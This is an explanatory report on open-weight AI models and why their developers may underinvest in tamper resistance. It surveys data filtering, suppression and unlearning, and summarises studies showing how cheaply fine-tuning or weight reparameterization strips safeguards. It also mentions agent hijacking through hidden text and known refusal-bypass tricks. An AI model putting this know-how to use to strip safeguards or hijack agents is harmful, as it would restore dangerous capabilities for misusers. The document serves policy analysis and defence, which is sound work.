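# Why developers of open-weight AI models may underinvest in tamper resistance, and how they could coordinate

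## Open-weight models, tampering and the developers involved

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the model responds to users. Amazon put its Ergo model, which has 1.1 trillion weights, online on 1 December 2026. TrustList's software directory entry, *Ergo*, lists the largest version of the file at 2.22 terabytes and the smallest at 626 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running a model of that size takes specialised hardware, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.

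Open-weight does not mean open-source. An open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the model, as Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, explains. Few developers go that far: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the usual definition's requirements on data. For misuse the distinction matters little, because the weights are the part that someone needs in order to repurpose a model. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on the company's servers and customers send requests to them over the internet. The best open-weight model trailed the best public closed one by about three months in early December 2026, by the measure of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

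### What a developer gives up on release

A company that runs a closed model handles every request on machines it controls. It can keep logs, close the account of a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack, screen questions and answers with a second program, and replace the model overnight if it finds a flaw.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls. It cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and they can go on copying and redistributing the file indefinitely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as the lack of an "undo button". The developer can publish a corrected version, but this does not fix the old copies, and the people who want the flaw are the most likely to keep them. Nor can the developer monitor use, because the model now runs on computers the developer has no access to. The screening program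 is separate software that sits between the user and the model, so anyone who runs the model themselves can switch it off without any skill.

Contracts do little to fill the gap. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to show how weak such terms are in practice. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely, though it probably could not have enforced this against a copy on a disconnected computer. It switched to a standard permissive licence with Gemma 4. Lambert notes that much of this licensing language has never been tested in court.

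### Safeguards and tampering

Whatever the developer built into the weights does travel with the file. A safeguard is anything built into a model to stop it helping with serious harm. It may be a trained refusal, where the model has the relevant knowledge but declines to give it, or missing knowledge, where the developer kept the dangerous material out of training. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, took the second approach and cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

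A safeguard on an open-weight model is comparable to a speed limiter on an electric bicycle. Once the bicycle is sold, the manufacturer can't stop the owner from disabling the limiter. Tampering with a model likewise means changing a downloaded copy so that its safeguards no longer work. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such changes. Stripping cost is the money, data and skill needed to defeat the safeguards and restore the dangerous capability, just as disabling the limiter takes tools, time and know-how. A manufacturer could also fit a weaker motor, which corresponds to missing knowledge in a model. The owner would then have no limiter to disable and would have to add power instead.

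Derestricting a bicycle makes only that bicycle faster, but someone who strips a model's safeguards can post the resulting file for everyone else to use. One sufficiently skilled person may therefore do the work for thousands who could not have done it themselves.

Safeguards can also fail without an attack. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

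### Who releases open weights, and how they earn from them

Someone who finds one open-weight model hard to tamper with can switch to another, so it matters who else releases models. Chinese companies have dominated the field. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated in mid-October that without two just-released American models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. Mistral and Amazon have since added strong models. The table lists the main developers, with a recent open-weight model from each.

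| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (also Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 | Paid access to its models |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Paid access, apps |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash | Paid access at low prices |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | Cloud computing, online retail |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | Advertising |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Chips |
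| Amazon | US | Ergo | Cloud computing, online retail |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss (2025) | Closed models |
| Google | US | Gemma 4 | Advertising, cloud, closed models |
| Thinking Machines Lab | US | Inkling 2 Small | Investors, a paid customisation service |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Paid access, corporate contracts |

The simplest way to earn from free weights is to sell access to the same model. Most customers do not own hardware that can run a trillion-parameter model and would rather pay by use. Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong, took in 954 million yuan ($142 million) in the first half of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*. About 86.5% of that came from its open platform and API, which let other companies' software call its models. Z.ai still spent more than twice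 its revenue on research and lost 2.07 billion yuan, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. DeepSeek competes on price. In *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, the software developer O'Claire (2026) found its V4 model listed at roughly a fiftieth of Anthropic's rate and wondered whether such prices were loss leaders.

A developer that sells access to its open-weight model has to compete with any hosting company that downloads the model and sells access too. Moonshot and Meta have responded with licences that require hosts with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have mostly used permissive licences that impose almost no conditions. Spending on open-weight models is still small relative to their use. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that routes requests to AI models. Open-weight models processed 7% of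 the text on that gateway in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*), but they accounted for only 14% of estimated spending that August (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*).

For the largest companies, a free model helps to sell something else. Amazon rents out Ergo through its cloud service for $1 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $3 per million output tokens, and it designed the model together with its own chips. Amazon also says customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Alibaba has a cloud business too, and other developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on its Qwen models, according to a survey by Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish weights, cited in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告*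 (2026). Some of those developers presumably become paying customers.

Nvidia profits when many companies need chips. According to Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, it fears a market with a handful of giant buyers who design their own chips, and open models keep the market broader than that. Nvidia also bought Hugging Face in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Meta's reasoning is similar. If models are cheap and plentiful, the products that rely on them become more valuable, and Meta owns many such products.

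OpenAI and Google make their money from closed models, and their open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, are a sideline. Younger American firms such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection, which makes a model named Beam, depend on investors for now. Hedlin writes that some open-weight developers report trouble raising capital because investors view a company less favorably when its main product is free. None of these sources of funding obviously depends on how hard it is to remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

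### What open weights are good for

Most of the benefits come from the same fact that causes the problem, namely that the user holds the copy.

Open weights give researchers the most direct access to a model. They can look inside it, alter it, and run exactly the same version years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Lambert regards this openness as the basis of scientific progress in the field, including progress on safety. Businesses care more about privacy. Falconer (2026) argues in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that hospitals, law firms and banks are often not allowed to send their data to an outside service, and that running a model on their own machines avoids this problem. He adds that firms want protection against a supplier that disappears or changes its terms.

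Open-weight models can also be cheaper than closed ones. In the Hugging Face survey, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of simple web page design, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens against $50. The comparison flatters GLM-5.2 because the task is narrow and Claude Fable 5 is very expensive. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, put the best open model of September 2026 slightly behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. Even so, several hosts can sell the same open-weight model and customers can switch between them, which puts downward pressure on everyone's prices.

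The argument about power is harder to quantify, but it matters most to many supporters. If a few companies hold the only capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Lambert lists distrust of any single group with that control among the main reasons people want open models. Mozilla gives smaller, more concrete examples. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has hardly any commercial market, and East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal.

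Little of this value might be lost if developers protected their most capable models better. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Downloads understate the importance of the large models, which most people reach through a hosting company. Still, models like the cassava one are not the ones people worry about. Estimates of the total economic value are also weak. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically and had to infer from research on open-source software.

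### Three ideas from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The people or organisations making the choices are called players, and a player's payoff is the net value of an outcome to that player, measured by whatever it cares about. A developer would care about revenue and reputation, and perhaps also sincerely want to avoid contributing to a disaster.

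Suppose two shopkeepers share a dark street. A lamp would cost 60 and bring each of them 40 in extra evening trade. If one shopkeeper buys it alone, that shopkeeper loses 20 and the neighbour gains 40. So neither buys it, and both payoffs are zero. This is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. If the two had split the cost, each would have gained 10.

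Street lighting is a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Protection against the misuse of AI is much like this. If a developer makes its model harder for attackers to misuse, it also protects many people who never paid for the work, including the staff and customers of rival developers. But while a street lamp lights its stretch of street whatever the neighbours do, a well-protected model may protect nobody if attackers can remove the safeguards from a competitor's model instead.

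Do developers who each act in their own interest leave the safeguards on open-weight models easier to remove than they and the public would jointly prefer? If so, could shared standards, consortia, conditional commitments, or pressure from liability and insurers move them to a better equilibrium, even if some developers don't take part?

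## What tamper resistance achieves and what it costs a developer

Whether developers invest too little in tamper resistance depends partly on what it achieves. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on texts they choose, as a hospital might do with its treatment guidelines. Much tampering is also fine-tuning, but on different texts, so researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives. They count fine-tuning in tokens or in steps, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights.

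### Filtering, suppression and post-training

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage checks each document for keywords taken from about 24,000 papers on risky areas of biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these keywords to raise concern and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples sorts the remaining documents into those that deal with the dangerous topics and those that only share their vocabulary, such as a textbook chapter on infection.

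Filtering can also work within a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They kept each document but masked its medical words and phrases, so that the model never learned to predict them. An article on farming that mentions a foodborne disease in passing would lose only that passage.

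Some knowledge will slip through any filter, so a developer can also suppress it during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reused the medical documents that their filter had removed. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they added one step in reverse, which made the model slightly worse at predicting the most heavily medical of those documents. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead steered what the model learned about each risky field into a separate block of weights, which the developer can delete before release.

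Post-training methods start from a model that already has dangerous knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests for it. Unlearning methods go further and are meant to disrupt how the model processes a topic internally. Some researchers also simulate tampering during post-training and train the model to withstand it.

Post-training seems to leave most of the knowledge in place, so fine-tuning has to undo only small, recent changes, and it can do this by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods, quickly stopped working, while filtering the pretraining data remained as effective as before. Fine-tuning can't uncover material a model never learned, so someone has to teach it, which takes suitable texts. Suppression during pretraining appears to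 last for a similar reason, though Glarou and Jaggi offer only tentative explanations of why it adds so much to filtering.

Filtering works on knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory technique, but apparently not on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text without toxic content were not consistently harder to turn toxic. Even without tampering, a filtered model can answer questions about the filtered material if the user supplies a document that covers it. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every test.

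### How much fine-tuning the safeguards survive

For their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They then tested the models on published exam questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, but about as well on general knowledge and common sense. The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models that relied on post-training.

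Ten thousand steps is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The exam questions and the accompanying collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a truly dangerous collection to require more expertise. They don't know how good the texts would have to be.

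In some fields, the data a developer would filter out is already public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists with tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

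The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. Recovery took about 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (billion billion arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4 to 5 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. As the model grew twentyfold, the compute needed for recovery grew at least thirtyfold, but recovery still cost under $80 for the largest model. The trend rests on a single training run for each combination of size and filter.

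Glarou and Jaggi measured how much suppression adds to filtering. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters and counted how many tokens of medical papers each had to be trained on to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding unlearning after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million, while adding suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, over 20 times as many as filtering alone. The advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters, so it may keep growing with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model processed in pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi call such budgets small.

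The table compares these experiments. The last two costs are rough estimates based on the price per operation from the protein study and the token counts from DETER.

| Experiment | Safeguard | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering (biology) | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million | About $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering (viral proteins) | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | $47 to $79 |
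| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering (medicine) | 1 billion | 0.10 million | Under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering and suppression (medicine) | 1 billion | 2.09 million | About 4 cents |

Filtering thus lasted for hundreds of millions of tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's. Much of this gap probably comes from how they measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi considered a model recovered once it could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, and a model presumably learns the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it learns the facts. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to exam questions. Their unfiltered model was also larger and contained more knowledge, so there was more to recover.

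It is also unclear whether these results hold for models as large as the ones people worry about. Amazon's Ergo has about 160 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. In the protein study, recovery took at most about 0.4% of the tokens used in pretraining, and this share rose with model size. If the same share applied to a language model that cost $20 million to train, recovery would cost around $80,000, which would deter some people. But Rathi and Radford found that in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took a smaller share of pretraining compute as models got larger. The $80,000 estimate could therefore be far too high.

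### Is the resistance real?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, doubt that filtering caused the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* at all. They point out that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same model, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. The choice among these sets, which they call the parameterization, affects how quickly fine-tuning changes the model's answers, but not the answers it gives before fine-tuning.

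Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models published by O'Brien and colleagues for 293 steps each on biology questions. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it was training on, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, which takes very little computation, and the same fine-tuning brought it to 69.3%. They could also rewrite the unfiltered model's weights so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had seen all the data. They concluded that the reported resistance was an artifact of how the model was parameterized.

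They support this with mathematics. Proving that a model contains no information about a dangerous skill does not certify it as tamper-resistant, because the skill may still be quick to recover. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input *x*, which is always +1 or −1, by a single weight *a*, and the forbidden skill is to return *x* unchanged. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so it always outputs zero and reveals nothing about the skill. Its error on the forbidden task is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0. A single training step of size 1 therefore moves the weight to *a* = 1, and the model performs the task perfectly.

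The mathematics rules out a certain kind of guarantee but doesn't show that filtering fails in practice, and Rosati and colleagues say filtering may still be useful. Their experiment is suggestive, but it ran for only about 3% of the 10,000 steps in the original study. A model can also raise its accuracy on the training questions by memorising answers. On unseen questions, the filtered model improved from 45.3% to 54.0% after the rewriting, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. Around 40% of the original gap therefore remained, although with only three runs per model that remainder could be chance.

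Results that researchers report for their own methods call for caution more generally. In a review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that inventors of a safeguard often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In other researchers' tests of the same safeguards, the best last for only several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

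The figure of several hundred steps describes post-training methods, so it is compatible with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the figure specifically to unlearning, and separately reports that filtering has a more than tenfold advantage over post-training. Outsiders have tested filtering much less, and one such test, by Rosati and colleagues, is discouraging. There is also little experience with filtering in commercial models. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they note that developers rarely disclose enough about their filters to explain why some work and others don't.

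A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Independent testers would take a filtered model and its unfiltered twin, put each into whatever form makes it learn fastest, and train both for well over 10,000 steps. They would score both on unseen questions and report all the texts, staff time and computing needed to strip the protection. If the filtered model still took several times as much effort, filtering would provide real resistance. If both models needed about the same effort, filtering would do little beyond making attackers find suitable texts. Repeating the test on much larger models would show which of the two trends with size holds.

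Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to assume that filtering stops people who lack either the texts or the skills, but only briefly delays a competent team that has both. This protection is still useful, since the first group is presumably much larger, and post-training alone provides less.

### What the developer pays

Filtering takes little computation. The second stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $12,000 at $4 per chip-hour. The percentage should be lower for a larger model, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also rises with the size of the model. Suppression adds one step for every fifty, which perhaps means 2% more computation, though Glarou and Jaggi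 have not yet accounted for this addition in their comparisons.

The cost rises if the developer wants to keep the dangerous capability for trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers, and publish a version without it. With filtering, each version needs its own training run, so five versions cost five times as much as one. The removable blocks of Roland and colleagues need only one run. In a small test on children's stories, the resulting model was about as good at ordinary material as a normal model that had received 94% of the training. If a commercial model lost the same 6%, the loss would cost the developer several times as much as running a filter.

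Filters also discard harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their strictest filter, which used only keywords, dropped 8.4% of pretraining documents. In the final part of pretraining, keywords alone removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the second stage lowered this to 5.0%, so nearly half of what the keywords had caught was probably harmless. The team made up the shortfall by repeating some of the remaining text. That is easy for a research model, but losing those documents might matter more to a developer that already trains on all the good text it can find.

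The loss is most noticeable in neighbouring fields. Rathi and Radford found that masking medical text slightly weakened their models in biology and had no effect on other subjects, but more aggressive filters lowered performance in all subjects. In DETER, the damage to biology at 1 billion parameters was about a third greater with suppression than with filtering alone. The protein models lost little, and on one task the largest filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins. Biology may be an easy case, however, because few customers need the most dangerous parts of it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. Hacking is close to ordinary programming, which many customers pay for, so Moonshot took a risk when it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

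Tamper resistance can also hinder customers who fine-tune for good reasons, because a model that resists learning medicine learns it slowly for a hospital as well as for an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered protein model on the same laboratory measurements, and the filtered model still predicted the effects of viral mutations less accurately. A company working on antiviral drugs would have good reason to choose a competitor's model. This matters most to developers that gain when others customise their models, such as Thinking Machines Lab and Alibaba. Rathi and Radford suggest a partial remedy for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer can teach the missing material to a separate version for approved customers fairly efficiently, without retraining from scratch.

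None of these experiments measured how much a developer loses by releasing a model later. Filtering adds days at most, and a developer can do it while preparing the rest of the data. But post-training and testing happen when the model is otherwise ready to publish. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving access in stages, so that the developer can watch for problems before it releases the weights for good. A developer could lose much of its lead over other open-weight models if it delays release by even a few weeks. That may help explain why Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests against deliberate fine-tuning before release.

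The largest potential cost is a failed training run. A developer may not discover until the end of pretraining that a filter has removed too much or too little, and Casper and colleagues warn that it might then have to start again. If a run costs $20 million and the filter adds a 5% risk of having to repeat it, the expected cost of failure is $1 million. The filter itself costs $166,000, or 0.83% of the cost of the run. Trials on smaller models reduce the risk, since the effects of filtering have followed fairly regular trends as models grow. The developer can also avoid a second run by releasing the model with a safeguard it knows to be weak.

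### Inventing a method and applying it

Most developers would not have to invent any of this themselves. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed the *Deep Ignorance* filter with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, partly on donated chips, and published the code and the models. Glarou and Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, have also published their code. Other developers can also avoid approaches that the inventors tried without success. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their safeguard by teaching models false information about biology, and found that this often increased the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

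A developer that adopts a published filtering method still has to fit the filter into its own systems. For each additional field, such as chemistry or hacking, it also needs a definition of what is dangerous and examples labelled by experts. Most of this work carries over from one model to the next, apart from updates as the science changes.

The other burdens recur each time the developer trains a model from scratch. It has to filter any new data, give up some useful text, accept weaker performance in neighbouring fields, test the result and risk a failed run. Outside researchers can reduce each of these burdens by improving the methods, but the developer still bears what remains.

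## The argument that developers invest too little

A developer that bears these costs will want something in return. The argument that developers underinvest in tamper resistance says that they get very little, and it rests on five premises:

1. The developer pays for tamper resistance.
2. Most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.
3. People who want to misuse a model can switch to a different one.
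4. Competitors' models are about as capable and about as easy to strip.
5. Customers do not pay extra for tamper resistance, and some dislike it.

If all five hold, each developer invests less than would be best overall, counting the developers' costs as well as the harm to the public.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a private laboratory maximises π − χ*J*, where π is its profit, *J* is the expected harm from the model, and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory bears. Society bears all of *J*. The smaller χ is, the less the laboratory gains from preventing harm.

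Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million and would prevent $20 million in expected harm. If the developer bears 1% of that harm, it gains only $200,000 by spending $1 million, so it doesn't add the safeguard. Now suppose that nine in ten misusers would switch to an unprotected model of similar capability, which is known as displacement. The safeguard would then prevent only $2 million in harm, and the developer would gain only $20,000.

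The argument doesn't depend on displacement. A developer with no competitors would also invest too little if it paid the whole cost, bore little of the harm and had customers who didn't care about tamper resistance. But displacement can discourage even a developer that wants to protect the public, because its spending then does less good.

### Can a good reputation repay the cost?

Tamper resistance does not cost a big company much, and a developer might recover the money if careful work earns it the trust of customers, governments and potential staff. The developer even benefits when misusers switch to a competitor's model, because the competitor then faces any scandal.

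But reputation depends on what outsiders can observe, and they mostly observe how a model behaves before anyone has tampered with it. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

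The comparison with the American models is a little unfair because they were closed models that CAISI tested with their external filters switched on. More importantly, CAISI measured only what people could get from GLM-5.2 by prompting it. A developer can therefore improve its next score by training the model to refuse more, whether or not those refusals survive tampering. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

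Investors do not seem to have demanded strong safeguards either. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, and its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in mid-July. The rise surely had other causes, but weak safeguards did not prevent it.

Reputation probably matters more to a company like OpenAI, whose closed models depend on the same brand as its open ones. For most developers, reputation would become a strong motive to invest only if someone regularly published how well their models withstood tampering.

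### Would fear of restrictions be enough?

Developers could bear much of the harm themselves if a disaster led governments to restrict open-weight models in general. Such restrictions are plausible, since members of the US Congress have repeatedly proposed allowing the open release of frontier models only if the risk is low, according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (2025).

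Developers take the possibility seriously. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and 21 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Of the seven American and French developers in the table of open-weight developers above, only Thinking Machines Lab is not on that list.

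The signatories have commercial reasons to want open models. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider adoption of AI would increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. TechRadar interprets the letter as an attempt to preempt a possible clampdown. This doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong, but it suggests that the signatories expect restrictions to cost them money, which the objection depends on.

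However, a ban would hit every open-weight developer in the country, whichever model caused the disaster. Suppose there are ten developers and a ban would cost each of them $500 million. One of them could spend $1 million on tamper resistance and reduce the chance of a ban by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $500,000 to the developer that pays and $5 million to all ten together, so the spending still isn't worthwhile for any of them alone. Fear of a ban therefore raises the private benefit of tamper resistance, perhaps by a lot, but most of the gain still goes to others. In this case, many of those others are competitors, who could in principle agree to share the work.

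Fear can also lead a developer to do something other than protect its models. Signing a letter takes almost no effort, and this one contains no pledge by the signatories to improve their own safeguards. The lack of a pledge is only weak evidence about their intentions, since a letter to lawmakers wouldn't normally include engineering commitments. A developer can also keep its best model closed. The AI Frontiers commentary describes how Meta delayed its largest open model in 2025 and OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models. American restrictions also might not hurt a Chinese developer much, and could even bring it customers.

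### Would regulated customers pay for it?

Hospitals, law firms and banks are natural customers for open-weight models. Because they have to answer to regulators, they may well pay more for the safer of two models.

This seems plausible for some kinds of safety. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against agent hijacking, in which text hidden in an email or document tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. Hijacking harms the customer running the agent, so customers have an obvious reason to care about it.

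Customers have much less reason to care about tampering than about hijacking. A bank is no safer because it is hard for a stranger to remove the safeguards from another copy of the bank's model. Developers might therefore put more effort into preventing hijacking than into preventing misuse, and GLM-5.2's results loosely fit this expectation. But the model also did better than other Chinese models on biology questions, so Z.ai has not ignored misuse, and one model can't establish a pattern.

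Customers and the public have one shared interest, which is refusals that survive fine-tuning. A bank would presumably pay for refusals that last through its own fine-tuning, but these would have to come from post-training, because filtering training data has not reliably changed a model's attitudes. Filtering is the more promising method, but the premise that customers won't pay for it looks about right, and a company that works on antiviral drugs might pay for a model without it.

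### A model in which customers do pay for safety

A developer may provide too little safety even when customers are willing to pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost.

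The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. The provider never pays for an accident, but it can charge more for a safer model because the firms will have fewer accidents.

It doesn't capture the whole gain, however, because the firms also have bargaining power. Let φ be the provider's bargaining power, which determines its share of the gain, and let ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describe how well its safety data carries over to the firms' own tasks. Assume that firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves. Tsoy's formulas then imply that

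provider's investment ÷ best investment for the industry = φ^(1/(1 − ρ)).

If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests only a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but they negotiate one by one, so they don't. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

The downstream firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because having fewer accidents gives a firm an edge over its competitors. When the provider does so much safety work that the firms do none, this competition can increase the provider's investment too. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

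Tsoy's main model has one provider and leaves out catastrophic risks. Every accident in it hurts a firm that pays the provider, whereas someone who removes an AI model's safeguards to attack a stranger may hurt neither the provider nor its customers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds open-weight models and finds that firms using them generally end up with less safety in total, but this follows largely from the assumption that the open-weight model has only a baseline level of safety.

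Still, the mechanism probably applies more strongly to open-weight developers. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines usually pays the developer nothing, however safe the model is. In that case, φ in the formula is zero.

### What developers report

If developers were investing heavily in tamper resistance, their publications would probably show some sign of it. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025 and selected the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October that year. They read the technical documentation for each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model family and noted what information it contained about five kinds of safeguard.

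| Practice | Families that mention it | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related data curation | 6 of 10 | A few sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, a paragraph for gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano and Phi-4, a section for Granite 3.3 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 | None |
| Tampering tests | 1 of 10 | A separate paper for gpt-oss |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | None |
| Ways to trace modified copies | 0 of 10 | None |

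The six mentions of data curation overstate how well these models are protected. Some concern data for later safety training rather than pretraining data, where filtering seems to matter most. Casper and colleagues also looked at several image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only two, FLUX and Wan2.x, came with any mention of safety-related curation, so known misuse had not obviously led to more reporting.

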